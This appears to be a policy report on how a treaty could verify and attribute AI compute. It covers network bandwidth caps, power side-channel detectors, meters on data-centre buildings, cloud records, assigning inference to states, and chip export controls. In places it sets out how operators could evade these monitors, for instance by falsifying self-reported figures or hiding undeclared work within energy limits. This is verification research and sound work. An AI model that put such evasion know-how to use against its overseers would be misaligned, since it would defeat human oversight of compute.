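In training, many copies of the model work in parallel on different parts of the data. After each batch, every copy calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each parameter should change. The copies then have to combine their gradients, because otherwise they would become different models. In inference, each copy answers its own users' requests without needing anything from the other copies.

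Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the size of this difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. For training, they assumed two bytes per gradient value and one exchange every ten seconds:

- 671 × 10^9 values × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 × 10^12 bytes per exchange
- sent and received every 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second

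For serving, they assumed a group of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token:

- 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

In round powers of ten, a group needs 10^11 bytes per second for training and 10^6 for serving, so training needs 100,000 times as much traffic. The inputs are rough, but the conclusion holds even if they are off by a lot. If the copies exchanged gradients every 100 seconds instead of every ten, training would still need almost 20,000 times as much traffic.

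### Capping the bandwidth

A treaty could use this gap by capping the speed of the network between groups of chips. Each group could still serve users, but the groups could not train a large model together. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype on two nodes (linked servers) with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Traffic between the nodes averaged about 1 gigabyte a second during training and 10 kilobytes a second during serving, again a 100,000-fold difference.

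They propose a cap of 1 megabyte a second for a system like theirs. At that speed, sending one set of gradients for the 671-billion-parameter model would take more than two weeks. Ordinary text service stayed far below the cap. Image generation came closest, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second, so a treaty would probably need different caps for different services. Inspectors would also have to allow for loading a model onto the chips, which always exceeds the cap.

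Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so an operator could report false figures. They also note that their models were small enough to fit on one or two chips, while commercial services spread a model over dozens and may produce different traffic. Future training methods may need much less communication, they add, although the low-communication method they tried was still clearly distinguishable from serving.

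A cap also does not prevent training inside one group. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has the computing power of about 182 H100s. Running at 40% of its rated speed, it could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, roughly a quarter of the European threshold. That is far too little to pre-train a frontier model but plenty to fine-tune one or train a smaller model.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap, because most of it is generating rollouts (practice attempts), which each copy of the model can do alone. The copies need updated parameters from time to time, and under the proposed cap, an update for the 671-billion-parameter model would take about as long as an exchange of gradients. A strict cap might therefore slow reinforcement learning on large models, provided that inspectors also controlled the exceptions for loading. This estimate is only a calculation, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin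 leave the effect on reinforcement learning for future work. The cap wouldn't affect models that generate training data for other models, because they can go for months without an update.

A cap is useful for a national account because inspectors don't have to watch each job. They could check the network equipment instead of the software, and record every chip behind a working cap as unavailable for large-scale pre-training. The record would still not show how much inference the chips did or what it was for.

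### Signals from a single chip

The current a chip draws changes from moment to moment with its work. Training includes a step that serving lacks, in which the chip updates the model's parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this update distinguishes training more clearly than any other step. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip briefly draws less power.

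Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and trained a program to sort the recordings into training, inference and other computing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, did without a probe by using once-a-second readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe, but trained a program only on recordings of permitted work. The program flagged anything that looked different.

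| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Supply current | Chip's own readings | Supply current |
| Hardware | One H200 | Nine Nvidia chip models | One H200 |
| Language models | 17 open models, 4 to 21 billion parameters | Many, up to DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | One model, 168 million parameters |
| Recordings | 930, of five seconds each | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
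| Main result | 97% of recordings sorted correctly | 98.2% accuracy at recognising training | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |

With any method of this kind, accuracy can fall when an operator disguises its work.

Kimpson's test is the closest to what an inspector would do, because the monitor ran continuously instead of analysing separate clips. It analysed five seconds of electrical current at a time and raised an alarm when three of five successive readings looked abnormal. It detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had inserted during serving, usually within about three seconds.

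The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, while the chip was idle. The chip served requests for less than half an hour of that time, which is too little to rule out a rate of up to about six false alarms an hour on a chip busy serving customers. Even at one per 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms from single chips and respond only when many chips in a cluster raise them together, as they should during a large training run, but nobody knows yet how well that works.

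Recording permitted work is another practical difficulty. When Kimpson made the recordings in a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of ordinary text generation from other days. Recording over several days solved this for one small model. A commercial data centre serves many models and replaces them often, so inspectors would regularly need new recordings. They would also have to witness the recordings being made, since a flawed set can make the monitor miss training without raising any alarm.

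Rahman and Tajdari's method would be much cheaper, because the readings already exist. It was also at least 99.4% accurate on chip models that the program had not been trained on. But the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the method would be reliable enough for a treaty only if chipmakers added a reporting system that the operator can't alter, which doesn't exist yet.

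### The meter on the building

Metering the power supply of a whole data centre would avoid the expense and intrusion of putting a sensor on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested in simulation whether such a meter could detect training. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together while they exchange gradients, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Serving users has no such shared rhythm because their requests arrive at different times.

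Their program looks for the rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. When the operator wasn't hiding anything, it detected at least 96% of simulated training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a site that only served customers would produce about three false alarms a day. Combining the results over the day reduced the chance of any false alarm to around one in a thousand.

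The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Utilities seldom record that often. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, reports that most US businesses have smart meters that record every 15 minutes or every hour. That would explain how the total load can look ordinary, as *How to Catch a GPU* describes, while a faster meter on the same cable detects a rhythm.

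This evidence is weaker than the evidence from single chips. The training part of the simulation is based on published descriptions of data centres, but the researchers designed the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real measurements. They also point out that some inference is rhythmic. A data centre processing a large batch of stored documents may repeat the same cycle of computing and data transfer, which the meter could misclassify as training. The rhythm also doesn't show how large a training run is. If a treaty allowed small runs, an inspector who detected one would need another way to determine its size.

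### Records and declarations

Companies that rent out chips already know a good deal about how customers use them. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers could use billing records and basic technical data to tell whether a job is large-scale training or inference, and how much computing it has used.

Records have two advantages over sensors as the basis of an account: they cover the whole year and they contain amounts. Among the methods here that yield a quantity, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates only providers' records as usable now. These records include the hours each customer used, the type of chip, the network layout and the power drawn. The paper also cites work in which a program identified AI training from such data with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though the users were cooperative.

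The drawback is that one provider's records don't include a company's own data centres, and nobody adds up a customer's use across several providers. Google, Meta and SpaceX own much of the computing their AI laboratories use, so they would be keeping the records used to inspect them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply chips to themselves. That would formally close the loophole, but the records would no longer come from an outside party, which is what makes a cloud provider's records valuable. Ansari finds that regulation in the EU, the US and the UK has relied on developers' self-reported figures, without an independent technical check.

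An operation counter inside each chip would provide better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chipmakers began now, a treaty body could start relying on it between 2032 and 2034.

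Until then, the realistic arrangement is for states to declare how they use each data centre and for inspectors to check a sample. Kimpson's monitor suits this well, because an alarm means only that a chip is doing something outside the declaration. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions and sometimes has an innocent explanation.

Sampling would keep the work manageable. If half of a country's chip-hours go to inference and inspectors correctly classify a random sample of 10,000 chip-hours, their estimate of inference's share will be within one percentage point of the truth 95% of the time. The selection has to be random, though. Because chips change jobs quickly, inspectors who announce their visits will learn only what a site runs while they are there.

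These methods work much better when the state wants to cooperate. In *Beyond Training*, the September 2026 paper that compared existing thresholds, Ansari also assessed twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but none of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not the results of attacks on working systems. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two. Ansari rated each mechanism separately, so a combination might do better. The finding still matters a great deal for a national account. Under domestic law a government checks a company, but under a treaty the government being checked may be helping the company or running the data centre itself,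 with the resources of an intelligence service.

Ansari's hardware paper suggests a more modest standard, borrowed from nuclear verification. Tampering should leave traces that inspectors can find, but equipment wouldn't have to resist every attack by a state. A state could still falsify the figures in its account, but it would risk exposure.

### From one chip to a country

Suppose the sensors and records worked perfectly wherever inspectors could use them. The national figure would still depend on the sites they couldn't enter. Let c be the fraction of a country's computing that inspectors can measure, and m the share of inference they find there. Since the rest could be all training or all inference, the national share lies between

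c × m and c × m + (1 − c)

If inspectors can measure 80% of a country's computing and half of what they measure is inference, then inference makes up between 40% and 60% of the national total. At 95% coverage, the range narrows to between 47.5% and 52.5%. More accurate sensors don't narrow it further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from computing that inspectors can't measure.

Secrecy will probably be the main reason for gaps. States will want to keep inspectors away from military and intelligence computing, and companies will worry about their designs. The worry is reasonable, because the signals that reveal training can reveal other things too. Gargiulo and Kulp mention research that recovered the structure and even the parameters of neural networks from physical signals. Slower, coarser readings should reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp's program lost little accuracy when they kept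 only one in every 256 of their original readings, and Rahman and Tajdari's worked with one reading a second. This suggests that inspectors could tell training from inference without recording much detail. Where a state refuses all access, the treaty body could count the site's whole capacity under whichever use carries more weight, so the state would have to weigh secrecy against a possibly higher count.

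Some sites may not be declared. Parshall calls finding them a question of completeness (have inspectors found all the chips?) rather than correctness (are the chips doing what the state declared?). Parshall studied groups of as few as 16 H100s, the largest size that could go unregistered under one draft treaty. Such a group uses about 26 kilowatts with its cooling, or as much as 20 American homes. No house could run one unnoticed, and steady use around the clock would look unusual on a business's own meter. Other locations would need a visit, and in many of Parshall's scenarios the United States would need around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as its workplace-safety inspectors make now.

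Small hidden sites hardly affect the account. A thousand groups of 16 chips add up to 16,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.1% of the roughly 16 million operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Only large undeclared data centres could distort a country's share, and they are much easier to find. Parshall notes that satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts.

Rollouts are a harder problem because they occur openly at declared sites. A chip generating rollouts performs the same operation as a chip serving customers, processing text and producing tokens. Suppose a developer uses 300 chips for pre-training, 300 for rollouts and 400 for customers. A perfect sensor would report 30% training and 70% inference. If the treaty counts rollouts as part of development, the correct split is 60% development and 40% customer use. Even an accurate sensor can't detect what the tokens are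 used for, and the treaty classifies compute by its use.

The best evidence of whether a data centre is doing training or inference is where its output goes. Answers to customers leave the data centre and are billed, whereas rollouts go to a training job. Inspectors could compare the tokens a site generates with the tokens it delivers to paying customers, and ask the operator to explain the difference. Free services and the developer's own research agents would complicate the comparison, and the operator supplies most of the records. Still, a large gap would be difficult to explain away year after year.

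### Catching a run and measuring a share

Most of this research aims to detect whether a site is training a model when it has agreed not to. A national account requires an estimate of what percentage of a country's computing goes to training and to inference, and a method that is good at detecting violations can be poor at estimating these percentages.

A sensor can miss most of a forbidden training run and still detect it. Suppose it recognises the run in only 10% of five-minute periods and raises a false alarm in 1%. Over one day, a site that breaks the rules would produce about 29 alarms and an innocent site about three. Inspectors would soon be able to tell the two sites apart, especially as large runs last for weeks. But if the same sensor were used to measure how much training took place, it would record only about a tenth of it, and watching for longer wouldn't correct the undercount.

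Even a very accurate sensor gives a distorted share. In ordinary tests, Rahman and Tajdari's program recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training. If p is the true share of training in chip time, the program would report

0.989 × p + 0.0306 × (1 − p)

| True share of training | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 51.0% |
| 90% | 89.3% |

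The distortion is small when training and inference take up about equal chip time and large when training is rare. A country whose data centres mainly serve customers, with 1% of their chip time in training, would appear to train four times as much as it does.

A treaty body can reverse the formula to recover the true share of training, but only if it knows the error rates at the sites in question. Suppose the true share is 10%, and the program wrongly labels 10% of other work at a real data centre as training, instead of the laboratory rate of 3.06%. The reported share would be 18.9%. Correcting it with the laboratory error rates would give 16.5%, still far too high. Error rates could easily differ between countries that use different chips and models, and the account would then shift duties between them because of measurement error.

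These are also shares of chip time. Converting them into operations requires knowing how hard the chips were working. A power meter helps less with this than it seems to, because the same amount of electricity could support very different amounts of computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on an Nvidia A100 of between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two.

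The three researchers then asked how much undeclared work a chip could do before its energy use contradicted the operator's declaration. In one test, the declared work took up 22% of the chip's capacity, and undeclared work equal to another 41% did not show in the total. The chip had done nearly three times as much as its operator declared. Their theoretical limit is higher still, at 116% of capacity. (It can exceed 100% because some number formats run faster than the declared one.)

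Further checks reduce the limit considerably. If inspectors re-run the declared work on their own chips and know the speed at which the monitored chip ran, the limit falls to 34%. If they can also assume that the undeclared work resembles the language-model computations that the researchers measured, it falls to 7.1%. It reaches 5.9% only if they can also assume that the chip's background power use is that of a working chip rather than a cold one. However, inspectors do not yet have a reliable way to observe a chip's speed from outside, and Kimpson and colleagues find that re-running the work gains them almost nothing if they don't know the speed. The figures also come from one type of chip, and no equivalent calculation exists for a whole data centre.

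The two tasks also differ in which chips matter. Parshall estimates that training a model with 10^27 FLOP in two years would take roughly 20,000 H100s, which is 0.4% of the stock in a country with 5 million H100-equivalents. If inspectors miss those chips, a ban on such runs fails, but an account of national shares would barely change. The account depends instead on the other 99.6%, most of which do ordinary commercial work that nobody is trying to hide, and on describing that work consistently across countries.

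With present methods, the split between training and inference would have to come from operators' records. Inspectors could use sensors to catch gross errors in them, and the treaty body could publish the result as a range. A range of ten or twenty percentage points would distinguish a country that mainly develops models from one that mainly serves them, but it could not rank two countries with similar mixes. The width of the range matters only to the extent that the treaty treats the two uses differently. If an hour of inference on a given chip counted the same as an hour of training, inspectors would need to know only how many chips a country had and how long they ran.

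## Which state a unit of inference belongs to

A treaty body would have to decide which country's account to enter each operation in, even if it knew exactly what every chip did. This is usually simple for training, because one developer runs one job at a single site or a few linked ones. Inference is harder to assign, because a provider can send one request to Ireland and the next to Singapore, and the users may live in yet another country.

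Suppose a company from state A trains a model there and runs it on 10,000 H100s in state B. It rents the chips from a cloud company based in state C, and its users live in state D. A treaty could attribute the inference to any of the four states.

| Basis | State charged | Control over the risk | Available data | How to shift the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | B | Can inspect the site or cut its power | Good on large sites, poor on chip numbers | Use a site in another country |
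| Owner of the chips | C | Can make the owner end the contract | Chip sales and company accounts | Transfer the chips to a foreign subsidiary |
| Renter of the chips | A | Can regulate the company that chooses the model and its customers | Mostly private contracts | Rent through a shell company |
| Developer of the model | A | Can make the developer change or withdraw the model | The developer's own logs | License the model to a foreign company |
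| User | D | Can punish misuse | Billing and network addresses | Buy through a foreign reseller |

The world total doesn't depend on which rule assigns chips to states, as long as every state uses the same rule. The 10,000 chips are in B, and their owner is in C. If B counts chips by owner and C counts them by location, neither state counts these chips. If B counts by location and C by owner, both count them.

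### Companies and countries

Epoch AI estimates separately who owns AI chips and who uses them, and the two sets of figures are very different for individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each used more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI says that both own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total and about three times as many as Google DeepMind used.

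Most of this difference disappears in a national account, because the companies that own the chips are American too. Attributing computing to the chips' owner instead of the renter would mainly move OpenAI's computing from one American company to another. National totals change only when companies build data centres abroad or rent chips from foreign owners.

American companies build abroad on a large scale. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American firms ran 18% of the projects but 48% by value, and Chinese firms ran 5% by value. These figures are for the firm that manages a site or sells cloud services from it, which in the example is C's company, not A's.

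The United States has 54% of world capacity by location. Counting 48% of the other 46% as American-run raises its share to about 76%. Richardson and colleagues could not identify who ran another 36% of the foreign projects by value, and if those were all American-run too, the figure would be 93%. An account could not use these numbers as shares, because the host countries also have a claim to the foreign sites, and adding their 46% to the American 76% gives 122% of world capacity. The 54% is also only a rough guide to AI capacity, since it covers large cloud data centres of every kind.

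Chinese companies that rent chips abroad create the opposite problem. If a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, a location-based account would count them as Malaysian, while a renter-based account would count them as Chinese. The difference between the two accounts may be growing. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported in November that Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity outside China because they feared tighter American restrictions.

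Data on such rentals are limited. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how Chinese firms legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. Ownership data don't fill the gap. Epoch AI groups all Chinese buyers together, does not explicitly model smuggled chips and does not fully break down a large "Other" category.

### Where cloud companies put their chips

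Location is the most researched basis for assigning inference to a state, but researchers have counted places instead of chips. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins listed the cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres around one city) of six large American and Chinese providers in October 2023. They recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent in each region, and interviewed ten experts. In a follow-up study of "compute sovereignty", Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu used the same method on nine providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the newer results.

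| | October 2023 census | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| – in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| – in China | 27 | 22 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| – with chips suited to training | 17 | 24 |
| – with chips suited only to inference | 13 | 9 |

In the 2023 census, the "Compute North" consisted of countries with Nvidia's A100 or H100, which are suited to training. The "Compute South" had only the V100, a chip from 2017 that is too slow for much training but can still run models. The "Compute Desert" was the rest of the world, where none of the six providers' regions had these chips.

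The interviews suggest that inference chips are more widely spread than training chips because some applications, such as voice assistants, feel slow if the server is too far away. Developers can send a training job to the United States without losing much performance, so providers concentrate their best chips there. Distance matters less for agents. A round trip across the Atlantic takes about a tenth of a second, while a model writing 35 tokens a second needs 29 seconds for a 1,000-token answer. If a treaty attributed inference to the state where the servers are, providers could therefore serve many customers from a country outside the treaty without customers noticing.

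The census is a poor basis for estimating national shares of compute. It counts a region once whether the region holds a hundred chips or 100,000. Providers keep the quantities secret, and none of the ten experts was able or willing to give a number. China had more regions with AI chips than the United States in 2023, but eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States and the other was in the Netherlands. The census also left out Google's own AI chips and private clusters.

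Some differences between the two studies' findings probably come from their methods. The 2023 census found AI chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru, while the follow-up found that Brazil was the only South American country with any. A stricter list of chips is a more likely explanation than three countries losing their equipment.

Describing chips as "suited only to inference" also means that they are unsuited to training. Most inference may well happen in countries that can also train models, because newer chips are better at both training and inference. The older V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 16 of them just to hold the parameters of Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter model in the earlier fleet calculation.

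The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, helped develop the method. Its paper *The geography of AI compute* reports that, in the 2023 data, 13 of the OECD's 38 members had chips suited to training and four had only inference chips. The other 21, including Spain, Poland and Norway, had neither. People in those 21 countries use AI, but a location-based account built on this census would show zero for each country.

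The OECD now uses smaller geographic units and ranks each one by its best chip. This shows more precisely where a customer could train a model, but it still doesn't show how many chips each unit has. A treaty body would need national declarations to count them. Norway already requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues report.

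### Who can reduce the risk

The host state can count the chips most easily and has the strongest legal power over the site. But it may know little about the model running there, and it can mainly respond by shutting the site down. The owner's state is in a similar position, since a cloud company can end a contract but does not usually decide how a customer's model behaves.

The developer's state can do much more if the developer keeps control of the model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order therefore stopped their use worldwide, regardless of where the chips were or who owned them. Fortune (2026) reported that access to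 Fable 5 returned about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls.

The same episode shows how hard it would be to assign inference compute to users' states. Anthropic restricted everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to GovConWire. A treaty could instead use the country of residence or the billing address, which providers often know. But users can hide their location with a virtual private network, and a multinational company may pay in one country for agents that its staff use in many others.

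Public data on users are too coarse for a user-based account. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* estimates that high-income countries bought 84% of US cloud computing exports in 2023, and upper-middle-income countries another 14%. This suggests a user-based account would put little of the burden on poor countries. However, the figures cover spending on all cloud services and exclude Americans, who are probably the largest group of users.

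Users' states have some control over misuse because they can investigate and prosecute the people responsible, but they can't correct a model that acts dangerously without anyone intending it. For the risk of such accidents, inference should count toward the state that can regulate whoever runs the model.

In the example, the renter and the developer are the same company, but a cloud company may also run someone else's model, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI receives part of the revenue but has no operational control over that computing. Attributing inference to the renter, or to the owner where a company runs models on its own chips, follows control more closely than attributing it to the developer. It also leaves fewer gaps if the treaty traces shell companies to their ultimate parent, as a US export rule has done since November 2026, according to Morrison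 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Models anyone can download

Counting inference toward the developer's state doesn't work for openly downloadable models. Suppose A's company publishes its model's weights, and a company from state E rents the chips in B to run a copy. A's government can't switch the copy off, and A's company doesn't know how many tokens the copy produces. E's company can also change the model or remove its safeguards. If it sells a modified version, the treaty body would have to decide at what point E's company became the developer.

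On the developer basis, A's total would rise whenever someone abroad started another copy of the model, and A could limit its duties only by discouraging open releases. Some governments might welcome that, given that the downloadable GLM 5.3 broke into Firefox. But states that want to restrict publication should negotiate a rule on publication, because counting later use toward the developer's state takes effect only after the weights have spread.

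Counting inference toward the renter's state avoids most of these problems. E becomes responsible for the copy that its company runs, and A's contribution still appears in the account as the computing used to train the model. However, a thousand renters would be harder to monitor than one developer, and some would be too small to notice. People can also run small open models on their own computers, where no cloud company has a record, but this probably adds little to a national total.

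### What carbon accounts can teach

Countries faced a similar choice over greenhouse gases. If a factory in B makes steel for a buyer in D, a territorial account charges the emissions to B and a consumption-based account charges them to D. The two are related by a simple formula:

consumption total = territorial total − emissions from making exports + emissions from making imports

The same arithmetic works for inference. If chips in state B perform 100 units of inference, 80 of them for foreign users, and B's residents use 5 units from abroad, B's total is 100 units when counted by where the chips are and 25 when counted by where the users are.

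The UN climate agreements use territorial accounts, largely because governments can measure what happens within their borders. Critics object that a rich country can lower its total by importing goods it used to make. Consumption-based estimates address this objection, raising Britain's total and lowering China's. But they depend on trade statistics and models of foreign industries, and no climate treaty uses them to set national duties. Governments report fuel for international flights and shipping separately from their national totals, partly because they could not agree on how to divide it.

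The comparison with carbon emissions fails partly because the buyer of AI inference may be the person who causes the harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever buys the steel, so the case for assigning emissions to the buyer is about fairness. Units of inference also differ in how dangerous they are, unlike tonnes of carbon dioxide.

A provider with spare chips in another country can redirect requests there within minutes, whereas relocating a steelworks takes years. An account based on a single day's use would be easy to manipulate, so a treaty body would need annual totals. Customs officers record steel as it crosses a border, but nobody does this for tokens. Providers' logs could in principle be more accurate than the industry averages used in consumption-based carbon accounts, but inspectors would need access to the logs and a way to check them.

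A workable compromise would count inference against the host state by default, and against the renter's state if that state agreed. In the example, B would count the 10,000 chips in its own total unless A agreed to take them. B would then have a reason to find out who rents its chips and to turn away customers whose governments refuse responsibility. This would not work for hosts outside the treaty, because they would have no total to count the chips in. Members would have to count their own companies' rentals in those countries automatically, using records the host might not let anyone inspect.

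## Rules and proposals that already reach inference

No government keeps a national account of inference, but several rules and proposals already affect how much of it a country or company can do. American export controls limit inference indirectly, by restricting the supply of chips. Some proposals would cap how fast a model runs, require developers to test it with long reasoning, or measure the model itself instead of computing power.

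### Caps on imported chips

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

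The rule sorted countries into three groups. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that 18 allies and partners could import advanced chips without individual licences, while countries under a US arms embargo, including China, got none of the new exceptions for AI computing. Most other countries could each import 790 million TPP under an allocation for 2025 through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Some buyers also had to certify that they would not pass chips on outside the favoured countries, even by renting them out over the internet. According to JD Supra, if an order exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, had to receive that certificate before the first delivery.

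These country limits were set in total chip performance and applied whether the buyer planned to train models or run them. The same rule also restricted exports of model weights, using a threshold of 10^26 training operations.

An import cap is easy to administer because the exporter already knows how many chips it has sold. But it covers only new imports, not chips already in the country or made there. TPP, like H100-equivalents, leaves out memory.

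The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the requirements. The Commerce Department complained that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. A treaty that ranks states by computing power could draw the same complaint. The rule may not have been formally repealed, since BIS (2026) still referred to a "non-enforcement policy" in guidance issued on 31 May 2026.

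An older requirement is still in force. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country. Unlike the allocations, which depended on where the chips were located, this requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is based.

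### The H20 and its successors

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American limits on chip exports to China. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a chip of its size would have needed a licence, but its memory is faster than the H100's. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later.

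Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended that reversal by calling the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and arguing that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A group of former officials and security experts opposed it, writing to Lutnick that the H20 was built for inference and that inference was behind the recent gains of reasoning models.

Lutnick's description is fair for pre-training. At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 H20s would take about 196 days to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, compared with about 29 days for the same number of H100s. The critics were right about running models, and their argument also applies to part of training. A developer could speed up its work on new models by generating rollouts for reinforcement learning on H20s and keeping its few faster chips for updating the model.

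In January 2026 the administration went further and allowed sales of stronger chips. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) gives two limits for a chip to qualify:

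- total processing performance below 21,000
- memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second

The second limit is on memory speed, which matters more for inference than for training. A chip at both limits would have 1.3 times the H100's arithmetic speed and 1.9 times its memory speed. Counting that chip in H100-equivalents would understate its capacity for memory-limited work by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about eight for the H20. Most other advanced chips still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

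The January rule, as published in the Federal Register, also caps a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and it requires buyers to screen remote users. The cap therefore rises when American customers buy more of the same chip. The think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that China could acquire computing power equal to nearly 900,000 H200s, or 2.3 million if the administration allowed every newly eligible chip. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory, so 900,000 H200s would count as about 900,000 H100-equivalents but could do as much memory-limited work as about 1.3 million H100s.

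Actual sales were far below that at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Restricted chips also arrive by other routes. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm's finding that more than 1.5 gigawatts of them have reached China, which would be about a million chips if they were all H100s. A treaty body that relied on export licences would miss nearly all of them.

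The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires Chinese companies to have a licence to rent large blocks of restricted chips abroad, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The rule treats remote access as an export, and companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for five more countries.

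SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond by training at home and running inference overseas, perhaps because inference can use many small rentals instead of one large block. In that case, a location-based account would record the training in China and the inference in the host countries. If it counted only training, the overseas inference would not count toward any state.

### A cap on the rate of inference

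The most direct proposal to limit inference comes from Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay revised in 2025. Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay, proposes two caps that countries would impose on AI systems they host:

- 10^27 FLOP for all the computation that goes into any output of a model
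- 10^20 FLOP/s for the rate of computation behind its outputs

Operators would have to report any model that exceeded a hundredth of either cap. They would start with quarterly estimates and eventually attach a cryptographic record of the computation to each output. A cluster running at the second cap would perform 10^27 operations in about 116 days.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* explain how to calculate the total. The operator starts from an output and adds up every earlier computation that could have changed it. This includes preparing the model's data, training and running the model, and training any larger model that supplied data for it. A distilled model's total therefore includes the computation used to train its teacher, whereas the EU's rules leave unclear whether that computation counts. The trace stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input. An operator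 might try to restart the count by making trivial edits, so a treaty would need to define "significant".

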